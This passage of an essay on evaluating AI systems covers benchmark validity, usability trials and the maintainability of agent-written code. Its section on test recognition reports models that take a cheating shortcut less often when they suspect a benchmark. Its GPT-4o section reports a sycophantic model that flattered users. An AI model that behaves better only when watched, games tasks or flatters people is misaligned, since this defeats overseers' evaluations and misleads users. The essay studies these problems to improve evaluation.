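D'Amour and colleagues found the same pattern in learned systems. They trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in the random numbers used in training. Their accuracy was almost identical on the standard test but varied much more on pixelated or otherwise altered images. Models for detecting eye disease likewise performed similarly on ordinary test images but differently on photographs from a type of camera not used in the training data.

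If a supplier retrains the benefits assistant and it again passes all 300 messages, the association can't assume it handles everything else as before. It needs to test conditions where the versions might differ, such as long messages, misspellings or tenants who change their story halfway through. A newer example is the 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o, described below, which looked good on the usual evaluations but behaved noticeably worse with users.

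### Optimising for the test

Developers see the scores and try to raise them. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. Goodhart's law, as people commonly state it, is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

Contamination is the most direct way for this to happen. Test questions, or close variants of them, get into the training data, and the model can then recall answers instead of working them out. For example, GPT-5.2 recalled a parameter from a project's release notes. Models also did significantly worse on new questions similar to those in GSM8K, and Bean and colleagues take this as a likely sign of contamination.

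Scores can also become inflated without any leak or cheating. Suppose a team tries 20 sets of instructions for the benefits assistant on the same 300 messages, and every version has a true success rate of 90%. Each score has a standard error of about 1.7 points. If the versions' errors are unrelated, the best of the 20 will score about 93% on average. The team will choose it and report a three-point improvement that doesn't exist. On a fresh set of messages, that version would score about 90%.

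Bean and colleagues therefore recommend keeping some tasks private and checking new ones for contamination. The association could keep 100 messages that the supplier never sees. It would have to replace them now and then, because each decision based on the results reveals a little about the messages.

### Models that recognise a test

A private test can still mislead if the model recognises it as a test and changes its behaviour. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) said in February that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. Evaluators sometimes notice this because the model mentions the test in its answer or written reasoning, but a model can also recognise a test without mentioning it. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports signs, from the institute's tests of unreleased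 models, that AI systems are losing several properties that let people monitor them.

A model that suspects a test may still act as it normally would. Anthropic tried to measure how often such suspicion affected the choices of its model Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviewed each transcript of an automated audit. A judge then scored the transcript from 1 to 10, where 6 or more meant that awareness of a test was connected to a concrete choice. cheema (2026) notes in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored 6 or more, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. But Anthropic said little about whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much, so a reader can't tell how to correct the audit's results.

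*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment that suggests how large the effect could be. The task had a tempting shortcut that counted as cheating. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour. For Fable 5.1, the same line made little difference (57% and 53%). The experiment was a couple of days' work on one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative.

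Suppose a model cheats 7% of the time when it believes that someone is measuring its behaviour, and 34% of the time otherwise. If it believes this in every test but in only a tenth of real jobs, the suite will report 7%, while its users get

0.1 × 7% + 0.9 × 34% = 31.3%.

Running more tests would only make the evaluators more confident in the 7%.

Evaluations can also make a system look worse than it is in use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety evaluations and in comparable real use. All six models did worse in the evaluations. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong idea of what the evaluation was testing. For example, an agent might think a blocked file was there to test whether it could get past obstacles,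 when the evaluators wanted to see whether it would respect the block.

Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the models. Telling them only that they were being evaluated made no significant difference. Naming the correct objective raised success rates substantially, and naming a wrong one lowered them. This may be compatible with peralice's result, because the added line also hinted at the objective by mentioning behaviour. If so, evaluators should worry less about whether a model suspects a test than about what it thinks the test rewards.

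Making tests more realistic would help, but it gets harder as models get better at spotting small differences from real use. OpenAI is starting to track the gap between evaluation and real use directly. According to its *How we measure alignment* (2026), the company also monitors models during training and deployment and stress-tests them through adversarial auditing. The association could compare the repair agent's behaviour in the suite with its behaviour in a sample of real jobs of the same kind. If the two differ, the association should trust the evidence from the real jobs.

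### The GPT-4o update that users liked

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and started to withdraw it within days because it was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains in unusual detail how the update passed the company's checks.

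OpenAI's offline evaluations of the update, which cover areas such as mathematics, coding, chat and personality, generally looked good. The safety evaluations that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, so they did not test whether the model agreed with everybody. OpenAI also gave the update to a small share of users in an A/B test and compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those for the existing model. These users seemed to like the update.

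Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They didn't explicitly report sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. The company had to choose between favourable numbers and the testers' vague unease, and it went with the numbers. It finished the rollout on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong and changed the model's instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

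OpenAI's published specification for its models explicitly discouraged sycophancy, and staff had discussed the risk for some time. But no evaluation in the release process tracked it, so the suite had poor content validity for a requirement the company had already written down.

Another weakness of the A/B test was that it relied on the same kind of user rating that had been used to train the model. OpenAI had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals, and believes that this helped to weaken the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. If people tend to reward agreement, training on their ratings will make the model more agreeable, and this will also improve its results in the test, so the test can't reveal the mistake. This is an example of Goodhart's law in a test with real users doing real tasks, so ecological validity alone isn't enough.

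Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy evaluations to the release process and treat problems with deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative and the A/B results looked good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and to offer some updates first to volunteers. Another lesson was that people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more often than they had a year earlier, and flattery does more damage there than in a request for a recipe. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement, said that no single default could suit all 500 million weekly users.

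### The case that benchmarks predict usefulness

Despite these failures, benchmark scores have some value for predicting performance in use. Salaudeen and colleagues note that when a new method improves results on several benchmarks, it also tends to improve results on new, real-world tasks.

Image recognition provides some of the strongest evidence. Simon Kornblith and colleagues (2018) took 16 networks trained on the ImageNet benchmark and tested them on 12 other image datasets. Accuracy on ImageNet correlated with accuracy on the new tasks at 0.96 when they retrained the whole network for each task, and at 0.99 when they retrained only the final layer. Benjamin Recht and colleagues (2019) made a new ImageNet test set by following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the models ranked in almost the same order.

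Benchmarks may therefore be much better at ranking systems than at predicting how well any of them will perform. A ranking is useful if the association only has to choose between two assistants, but less useful for deciding whether either can answer tenants without an adviser checking, because that depends on the assistant's error rate.

A high correlation across many models can also be misleading for a buyer who is choosing among the best few. Suppose benchmark scores and usefulness correlate at 0.9 across all models, and the models on the shortlist have only a fifth of the overall spread in scores. If the relationship is linear with the same scatter throughout, the correlation within the shortlist is

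(0.9 × 0.2) / √(1 − 0.9² + 0.9² × 0.2²) ≈ 0.38.

The benchmark would easily separate a current model from one three years old, but would be a weak guide to which of this month's models to buy. Hua found that losing access to Fable 5 hardly affected how much code developers merged, which is consistent with this, although those developers were already merging nearly everything.

The image results also compare one recognition task with another, so they are weaker evidence for jobs that depend on a conversation with a person. In a trial of medical chatbots, people using the models did much worse than the models alone.

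### Why field data need designed measurement

Records from real use have the best possible ecological validity, so an association might skip the suite, launch the assistant and count the complaints. But most organisations collect such records for reasons other than evaluation, and *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) shows what can go wrong when people use them to compare systems.

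California required companies testing self-driving cars to report how many miles they tested and how often the automated system disengaged. Ranking the companies by disengagements per mile could mislead, because one company may test on empty suburban roads and another in city traffic. The reports also left out private roads and some testing outside California. A company could improve its rate by choosing easier routes.

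US federal crash reports have different problems. Several reports may describe the same crash, and some companies have better access to crash information than others. The reports also don't include miles driven, so a company with more cars on the road can appear less safe even if its cars are safer.

Lin and colleagues consider Kusano and colleagues' study of Waymo's driverless cars stronger because it compared crashes over 7.14 million miles with an estimate for human drivers. The comparison still depends on matching the roads, places and conditions, and severe crashes are so rare that demonstrating a difference in them takes hundreds of millions of miles.

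The same mistakes are easy to make with the benefits assistant. Suppose the association runs an old and a new version side by side. The new version gets 60 complaints from 30,000 messages and the old one gets 40 from 10,000, so the new version has more complaints but half the complaint rate (0.2% against 0.4%). It still may not be better, because staff may be sending it only simple questions. And a tenant who is wrongly told that they aren't entitled to the allowance usually doesn't know there is anything to complain about, so the most serious errors hardly appear in either count.

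Lin and colleagues propose an "evaluation contract", in which evaluators state the assumptions behind a comparison before interpreting the data. For the association, the capability might be giving correct advice about the heating allowance, and the outcome might be an adviser's verdict on each conversation. The exposure would be the number of conversations about the allowance, and the domain would be all tenants who write in, including those with lodgers or limited English. The contract would also state how the association selects and records the conversations, and what it compares the new version with.

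The association could then assign incoming messages to the two versions at random and have an adviser check 200 randomly chosen conversations from each, without knowing which version wrote the answers. Random assignment makes the mix of tenants similar for both versions, and the adviser can catch wrong answers that no tenant would report. An adviser should still be ready to correct serious errors at once, because these tenants will act on the advice.

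Someone also needs access to the data. Lin and colleagues point out that a system's operator often has the most complete records and an interest in the result. Waymo could supply the mileage that public crash reports lacked, but outsiders then had to rely on the company's account of its own cars. If the assistant's supplier keeps the conversation logs, the association should secure access to them in the contract before launch, since it will have much less leverage once tenants depend on the service.

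## Usability: what people achieve with a system that scores well

Suppose an adviser checks the benefits assistant's conversations and finds that 95% of its answers are right, given what each tenant wrote. The association still doesn't know how many tenants get what they are entitled to. If 80% of tenants mention every fact that matters, and 80% of those who receive a right answer understand and act on it, about 61% get the right result (0.95 × 0.8 × 0.8).

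Usability in ISO's sense depends on whether people reach their goals. To measure it, an evaluator has to record how well the person did, which may differ a lot from how good the system's answer was.

Trust is one reason for the difference. Suppose an adviser gets 60% of questions right alone and has an assistant that gets 90% right, with mistakes unrelated to the adviser's. If the adviser always follows the assistant, they will be right 90% of the time. If they follow it on a random half of the questions, they will be right 75% of the time. If they can always tell when it is wrong and answer those questions alone, they will be right 96% of the time.

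Checking also takes time. If people check every answer and redo the ones they reject, the assistant saves time only when

time to ask and check < *a* × time to do the job unaided,

where *a* is the share of answers they accept. For an hour's job and an acceptance rate of 50%, asking and checking must take less than 30 minutes.

### A trial of medical chatbots with 1,298 people

*CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a 2026 poll in which 32% of American adults said they had used a chatbot for health information in the past year. Of the people who use AI this way, 41% said a major reason was to look things up before deciding whether to see a provider. A misunderstanding could therefore keep someone from seeing a doctor.

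In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (February 2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues tested whether chatbots help with that decision. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. They agreed on the best course of action for each, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the relevant medical conditions.

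The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK to play the patient and randomly assigned them to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, which was mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Each person did up to two scenarios, giving 600 responses per group. An answer about conditions counted as correct if it named at least one condition on the doctors' list.

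| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| Control group | Under half, but more than the people using models | No significant difference from the people using models |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users (95% interval 1.45 to 2.13). People who used the chatbots were therefore worse at working out what might be wrong, and the chatbots didn't help them decide what to do. Yet people who had used GPT-4o were more likely than the control group to recommend language models for medical purposes, so a satisfaction survey alone would have favoured the chatbot.

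Much of the information got lost before the models made any suggestions. GPT-4o mentioned a relevant condition in 65.7% of its conversations with participants, Llama 3 in 67.0% and Command R+ in 73.2%. More got lost afterwards, since participants' final answers named a relevant condition at most about half as often. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, 34.0% of them relevant. Participants listed an average of 1.33, 38.7% of them relevant, so they did barely better than someone picking from the models' suggestions at random.

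Bean and colleagues also read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out important information, and only seven of those users mentioned more symptoms later. The models made mistakes too. One recommended calling an incomplete American phone number and, in the same conversation, the Australian emergency number.

In one example, two people described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to get emergency care. Only the second had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly. Sudden onset is a standard warning sign of a brain haemorrhage, so the advice reasonably depended on it, but a doctor would have asked the first person how the headache started.

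Exam cases come with the relevant facts already selected, whereas a doctor has to draw them out of the patient. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls this missing step the "preformulation gap". In a classic study of 80 new outpatients, doctors' diagnoses based on the referral letter and the patient's history matched the final diagnosis in 66 cases.

This may explain why exam scores predicted so little in the trial. The researchers tested the models on 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. The models usually scored above the 60% pass mark, but their scores on a topic were largely uncorrelated with how well people did on the matching scenario. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the exam questions while fewer than 20% of its users answered correctly.

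An expert quoted in heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement* finds the comparison between models alone and models with users somewhat misleading, because people with expertise probably wrote the prompts for the models alone. This is a fair criticism of the 94.9% figure, but vendors' benchmark scores have the same problem, and it doesn't affect the comparison with the control group.

A more serious limitation is that nobody in the trial was ill. Someone with a real headache doesn't need a written scenario to know when it began, and has more reason to keep asking questions. But real patients may be frightened or in a hurry, so the trial could understate or overstate how well they would do.

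### What newer medical systems add

The data are from August to October 2024, and all three models are now very old. Current models know more and may ask better questions, so the percentages shouldn't be used to judge them. There is much less evidence about how well people do with newer systems.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* tested it on 60 cases written by clinicians, each under 16 conditions, for a total of 960 responses. ChatGPT Health recommended care that wasn't urgent enough in 52% of the emergencies. However, no patients took part, and *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues that the format of such tests causes some of the failures they record. Real users might therefore get better or worse advice than the test suggests.

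A Google chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients at one hospital while physicians watched. According to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), the physicians never stopped a conversation on the preset safety grounds, though they corrected or added to as many as six. By the 3/*n* rule, no stops in 98 conversations supports a stop rate below about 3%. The study had no comparison group, so it couldn't show whether patients were better off than with the usual procedure.

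Users with medical training may benefit more. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, researchers gave a language model to a randomly chosen half of 68 students. Those with the model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for the others. Medical students know which details to give the model and can recognise a plausible diagnosis, but these students were also working on prepared cases, so it's hard to say how much of the benefit came from their training.

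### Developers who felt faster than they were

METR ran a randomised trial of AI tools with 16 developers who had an average of five years' experience on their projects (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The developers listed 246 real tasks they wanted to do, and METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

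The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards estimated that it had cut their time by 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer when they could use AI. A task that takes two hours without AI would take about 2 hours 23 minutes with it, while the developer would believe it took 1 hour 36 minutes. Outside experts were further off, with economists predicting a 39% reduction and machine-learning researchers 38%.

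Screen recordings suggest that some of the extra time went into writing prompts, waiting for the AI and reviewing its output, though developers spent less time writing code and looking things up. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. Assuming they had to redo everything they rejected, AI would have saved time only if asking and checking took less than 44% of the time needed to do the work without it. Becker and colleagues also think that the developers' deep knowledge of large, mature projects made AI less useful to them, and that people starting new projects could well have been faster with it.

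*Vibe Coding* (2026), a review, traces the well-known claim that developers work 55% faster with GitHub Copilot to an experiment in which 95 people each built one simple web server. A later field experiment in three organisations found roughly half that gain. A self-contained exercise with visible tests is close to a benchmark task, so it isn't surprising that the gain was smaller in ordinary work.

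The follow-up, which METR (2026) reported in February, started in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers. Its results are more favourable to AI but harder to interpret:

| | Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

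Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, so some refused to join METR's late 2025 trial, and 30% to 50% of participants held back tasks they didn't want to do unaided. The trial therefore missed many of the people and tasks for which AI probably helps most. METR also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to report their time. METR believes that developers had become faster than in early 2025, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much faster. A reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, estimated speedups of 5% to 25% depending on the context.

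Self-reports from 2026 are far higher. In a survey of 349 technical workers between February and April, METR (2026) found that the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of the increase in the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times. Respondents can sincerely report both, because AI may let a researcher build a dashboard in an hour that would have taken a week, but the researcher would never have spent a week on it. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains in value. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to respond.

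Hua offers some evidence that doesn't depend on self-reports. When developers switched to models that scored 5 to 18 points higher on SWE-Bench Pro, the number of changes they merged per week rose by an estimated 2.4% compared with developers who didn't switch. The interval runs from −4.9% to +10.2%, so a useful gain is possible. But trivial and important changes count equally in this measure, and the developers chose when to switch.

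I think the current tools probably save many developers time, but an employer can't tell how much from the tools' test scores or their users' impressions.

### Two studies in which AI helped clinicians

In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, AI improved breast cancer screening. Gommers and colleagues published the full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read most scans, and two read those with the highest scores. In the control group, two radiologists read every scan without AI.

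Screening caught 80.5% of the cancers in the AI group, compared with 73.8% in the control group, without more false alarms. Interim results had shown that AI reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44%. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, though that difference could be due to chance.

An evaluation suite of stored mammograms could measure how well the software recognises cancers that doctors already know about. It couldn't show how radiologists would respond to the risk score, or whether one radiologist with AI could safely replace two without it. The trial could show both because the researchers randomly assigned each woman to a procedure, then waited to see which women with a clear result later developed cancer. The trial used one AI product with experienced radiologists, so another product or a less experienced team would need its own evidence.

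The second study took place at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi. Korom and colleagues (2025), from Penda and OpenAI, studied a tool based on GPT-4o that read the clinician's notes during a visit and interrupted only if it detected a possible mistake. They compared 39,849 visits at 15 clinics to clinicians with and without the tool. Independent physicians who reviewed a sample of the records found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

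This is good evidence that a language model can help in ordinary care, even one as old as GPT-4o. Much also depends on how people use it. Korom and colleagues say the results required both a tool that fitted the clinicians' routine and active encouragement to use it. However, OpenAI helped to study its own product, and the physicians judged care from written notes, which the tool also prompted clinicians to improve. Patients' reports of whether they felt better didn't differ significantly.

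GPT-4o thus helped clinicians in Nairobi but not the British public. In Nairobi, a trained person examined the patient, recorded the facts for the model, and could judge its warnings. In the British trial, people without medical training had to do all of this themselves. But training isn't always enough. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, and worse than the AI alone.

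### Utility as a change in capability

Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, propose a general definition of what these trials try to measure. They define utility as the change in a person's ability to achieve a goal because of an AI system:

**U**(*u*, *G*, *y*, *D*, *t*) = **C**_after(*u*, *G*, *y*, *D*, *t*) − **C**_before(*u*, *G*, *D*, *t*)

Here *u* is the person, *G* the goal, *y* the AI system and its outputs, *D* the context of use and *t* the time of measurement. **C** is a list of measurable indicators, such as decision quality, safety and how much the person remembers. Utility therefore has a separate value for each indicator, and can be positive for one and negative for another.

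The definition puts the person's result where a benchmark puts the model's answer, but it leaves a difficult choice about what to subtract. Mondal and Bhardwaj allow two baselines. One is the person's ability before they ever used the system, which suits questions about lasting change. The other is their unaided ability at the same time *t*, which suits questions about immediate help. Suppose a new benefits adviser starts using the assistant in January:

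| | Questions right out of 100 |
|---|---|
| The adviser in January, before using the assistant | 60 |
| The adviser in July, with the assistant | 85 |
| The same adviser in July, without it | 55 |
| A similar adviser in July who never had it | 75 |

The assistant's utility in July is +25 with the first baseline and +30 with the second. Both figures are too high. The first includes everything the adviser would have learned anyway in six months. The second rises when the adviser's own skill falls, so it would be +40 if the adviser could answer only 45 questions without help.

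Compared with the similar adviser, the gain is only 10 with the assistant, and the loss is 20 without it. A randomised control group provides this comparison, which fits Mondal and Bhardwaj's description of utility as a counterfactual change. They also recommend comparing people alone, AI alone and the two together. I would go further and make the control group the default baseline.

How much the loss of 20 matters depends on the job. An adviser may have to answer questions during an outage or notice when the assistant is wrong. A tenant who makes a single claim for the allowance needs the money and probably doesn't mind forgetting how the rules work.

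There is some evidence that such losses happen. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied Polish doctors who had started using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the clinics introduced it and 22.4% afterwards. This wasn't a randomised trial, so other changes at the clinics could have caused the drop.

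In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 54 computer science students to build a small web game with either an agent that edited their code or a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples. Students with the agent finished faster and more accurately, but scored much lower on questions about their own code. When they then had to extend the game without the agent, they did only slightly better than the others, despite starting from better code. They still preferred the agent. The students took the test right after the task, so the experiment measured how well they understood one program and can't show whether they lost any skill over time.

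Few studies run long enough to establish what people achieve with a system that scores well. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026) reviewed 45 papers on coding assistants and productivity, and only six were long-term studies.

Another problem is that combining the indicators into one number requires someone to choose the weights. In an invented example, Mondal and Bhardwaj give a coding assistant a utility of +0.4 for senior engineers, −0.3 for juniors and −0.5 for security review. With equal weights the average is −0.13, but weights of 70%, 20% and 10% make it +0.17. They recommend reporting the separate values and treating any total as a summary.

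Mondal and Bhardwaj accept that measuring people's results over time is expensive, but argue that the expense should be weighed against the cost of the harm it prevents. Some of these studies are cheaper than one might expect. Bean and colleagues paid participants £2.25 each, or about £2,900 for all 1,298, although the doctors' and researchers' time would have cost far more.

Delay is harder to avoid. By the time the medical chatbot trial appeared in a journal, the models it tested were well over a year old. A company that replaces its model every few months can't wait two years for each result. It could keep the scenarios, scoring and recruitment ready and rerun a smaller trial for each major version. Such a trial would need about 390 responses per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 44% to 54% in correct decisions.

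### When simulated users can stand in for people

Testing with simulated users is much faster than testing with real people. Mondal and Bhardwaj suggest using models to play particular kinds of people, such as a junior developer under deadline pressure. But they say the sharpest objection to their proposal is that a simulated user may share the blind spots of the system under test.

Bean and colleagues tested this by rerunning their trial with GPT-4o as the patient. In each of 300 conversations, it read the scenario, consulted one of the three models and answered the same two questions. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, compared with less than 34.5% for real people, and chose the right course of action 57.3% of the time. Their choices were also far too uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten simulated patients chose the right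 action or none did.

A biased simulation could still be useful if it showed which scenarios were hard for people. For the course of action, when simulated patients did 10 points better on one scenario than another, real people did only 2 to 3 points better. For naming conditions, there was no relationship. With ten scenarios per model, these estimates are rough, but they give no reason to trust the simulation. Its instructions said that the patient had no medical knowledge, but GPT-4o may have used its own to choose which symptoms to mention and which suggestions to accept.

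Developers often check simulated users by asking people whether the conversations look realistic. In *VeriSim* (2026), a system that simulates patients who communicate poorly, human evaluators rated the conversations 4.05 out of 5 for realism on average. But a conversation can look realistic even if real patients would have made a different decision at the end.

A better check is to give real and simulated users the same tasks and compare their results. The averages, the spread, the order of the tasks from easy to hard, and the results for each group of users should all be close. The comparison should also include two versions of the system, to see whether simulated users do better with the same version as real users. It needs to be repeated when the system changes substantially, because a simulation that predicted people's mistakes with the old system may miss the ones they make with the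 new one.

If simulated users pass this check, evaluators can use them to reduce the number of real participants a trial needs. With plenty of simulated conversations, a standard statistical adjustment can cut that number by a fraction of up to *ρ*², where *ρ* is the correlation between simulated and real users' results on the same cases. The maximum reduction is 81% for a correlation of 0.9 and 9% for a correlation of 0.3.

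Even an unchecked simulation can find faults. If the benefits assistant never asks a simulated tenant about lodgers, the developers can read the conversation and fix the problem without knowing how many real tenants it affects. A run of successful simulations is much weaker evidence. Mondal and Bhardwaj wouldn't let simulated users certify a system on their own, and the association shouldn't either. Before launch, it could randomly assign a few hundred tenants to the assistant or the existing phone line, then check a month later who was entitled to the allowance and who had claimed it.

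## Maintainability: whether the work and the system can be changed later

Suppose the trial goes well and the association launches the benefits assistant. Within a year or so, the benefits office will change its rules, the supplier will replace the model, and staff will ask for new features. Any software a coding agent writes for the association will need changes too. This raises two separate questions. Can people or agents later change what an AI system produces, such as code? And can developers correct and update the system itself without losing what earlier tests showed about it?

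A test run once on finished work can't show whether the work or the system can be changed later. The deposit program that repeats the interest rate in 40 places gives the same refunds as one that sets it on a single line, so both pass the same suite. The difference appears when the rate changes and somebody updates only 38 of the 40 places. Likewise, if the supplier replaces the assistant's model in September, the 300 correct answers from June came from a system that tenants no longer use.

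### Two experiments on inherited code

The direct way to measure how maintainable code is would be to have someone change it and see how well that goes. Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, do this with a method called CodeThread:

1. They take a task from a benchmark such as SWE-bench Verified and delete the contents of the functions involved, leaving only their names and inputs.
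2. An agent rewrites the missing functions. Its version has to pass the tests for existing behaviour and still fail the tests for the benchmark task, so that the task remains to be done.
3. The same agent then attempts the benchmark task twice, once starting from its own version and once from the original human code.

Both attempts use the same task, agent and tests, and differ only in who wrote the starting code. Patel and colleagues tried four models on four benchmarks. In 12 of the 16 combinations, the model solved fewer tasks when it built on agent-written code. The largest drop was 13.1 percentage points, for GLM 4.7 on SWE-Bench Pro. The model solved more tasks with agent-written code in three combinations, and the same number in one.

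Some of these differences come from very few tasks. The comparison on FeatBench, a benchmark of new features, covers only 16 tasks, so GPT-5's drop of 12.5 points there is two tasks, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's gain of 6.2 points is one. Pooling all 406 tasks that the four models share gives less noisy results. When building on agent code, GLM 4.7 scored 9.6 points lower, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and MiniMax M2.5 each scored 6.2 points lower, and GPT-5 scored the same. The average drop was 5.5 points.

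*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on successive changes to the same project. Its benchmark, SWE-Maintain, has 100 sequences of three changes from the histories of 50 Python projects. An agent makes the three changes in order, building on its own earlier work. It also attempts the second and third changes starting from the developers' code at that point in the project. Five coding systems, each run with two models, produced 1,996 pairs of attempts at the same change, one from each starting point.

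Counting only whether the new task succeeded, agents did 5.6 points worse on their own code. The gap grew to 14.0 points when the tests from earlier tasks also had to pass:

| Agent's own starting code | Pairs | Success from developers' code | Success from agent's own code | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% | −14.0 |
| Already fails earlier tests | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% | −21.9 |
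| Passes earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% | +2.3 |
| Passes earlier tests, new task not already solved | 619 | 54.3% | 57.0% | +2.7 |

The disadvantage of building on agent code therefore comes almost entirely from the two thirds of cases in which the agent had already broken something or left it unfinished. In the last row, the 95% interval runs from −0.5 to +6.1, so working agent code was at most slightly worse to build on than the developers' code, and may have been better.

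Agents almost never repaired the faults they inherited, and sometimes spread them. In one project, an agent had to let a library read a patch from text. Its code dropped the line endings when it split the text into lines, and failed the hidden tests. In the next task, the same agent found its own faulty code, copied the approach and failed again. It succeeded at that task when it started from the developers' code instead.

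The agents couldn't see the tests they were failing. A real team would normally keep the tests from earlier tasks in the project, where an agent could run them after each change. The 14-point gap is therefore a good reason to keep those tests, but it is probably larger than the gap a team that already keeps them would see.

### Why the two experiments disagree

When the starting code passes its tests, CodeThread shows a loss of about 5.5 points and SWE-Maintain shows none. One possible reason is that CodeThread used models that are now about a year old, while SWE-Maintain used GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

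The projects also differ in size. Half of SWE-Maintain's projects have fewer than about 1,750 lines of Python, which an agent can read in full before changing anything. CodeThread's biggest losses were on SWE-Bench Pro, where the later change touches about five files on average. A misleading function does more damage when the agent can't check everything that uses it.

The selection of cases matters too. SWE-Maintain's 647 cases with passing code are those in which the agent had done well so far. They were much easier than the rest even when the agent started from the developers' code, with a success rate of 54.3% against 23.7%. Also, 55 of SWE-Maintain's 200 later tasks are unrelated to the earlier ones, so the quality of the agent's earlier work could hardly affect them. In CodeThread, by contrast, the later task always depends on functions that the agent has just rewritten.

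Models' memory of the original projects might also favour the human code in CodeThread. OpenAI found that models remember details of the projects in SWE-bench Verified, and a remembered fix fits the original code better than it fits a rewritten version. The same could happen in SWE-Maintain, but its projects are less famous.

Neither result safely generalises to all agent code. A small project with thorough tests resembles SWE-Maintain's favourable cases, but a team with a large project should assume that CodeThread's loss applies until it has evidence otherwise.

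Code in a small project can also pass the current tests and still cause problems later. Another agent in SWE-Maintain had to make a scheduling library work with a newer version of Python. The developers had fixed the incompatible names once for the whole file, but the agent fixed only the places the task exercised. Both versions passed the tests for that task and the next. Later code from the project's history relied on the general fix, and 8 of 10 tests then failed on the agent's version. The example is slightly unfair to the agent, because developers working with its version would probably have noticed the missing names as soon as they ran their new code.

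### Why standard code metrics predicted little

It would take much less work to calculate maintainability from the code itself, using metrics such as cyclomatic complexity, which counts the independent paths through a function. Patel and colleagues checked whether such metrics explain their results, using the 454 cases in which an agent succeeded from only one of the two starting points. In 64.3% of those cases, the agent succeeded from the human code.

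Four standard metrics of complexity and size, applied to the starting code, didn't predict which version would succeed. The intervals are wide, so moderate effects are possible. A better predictor was whether the agent's version handled invalid inputs or errors differently from the human one. When it did, the odds that only the human version would succeed were 1.83 times as high.

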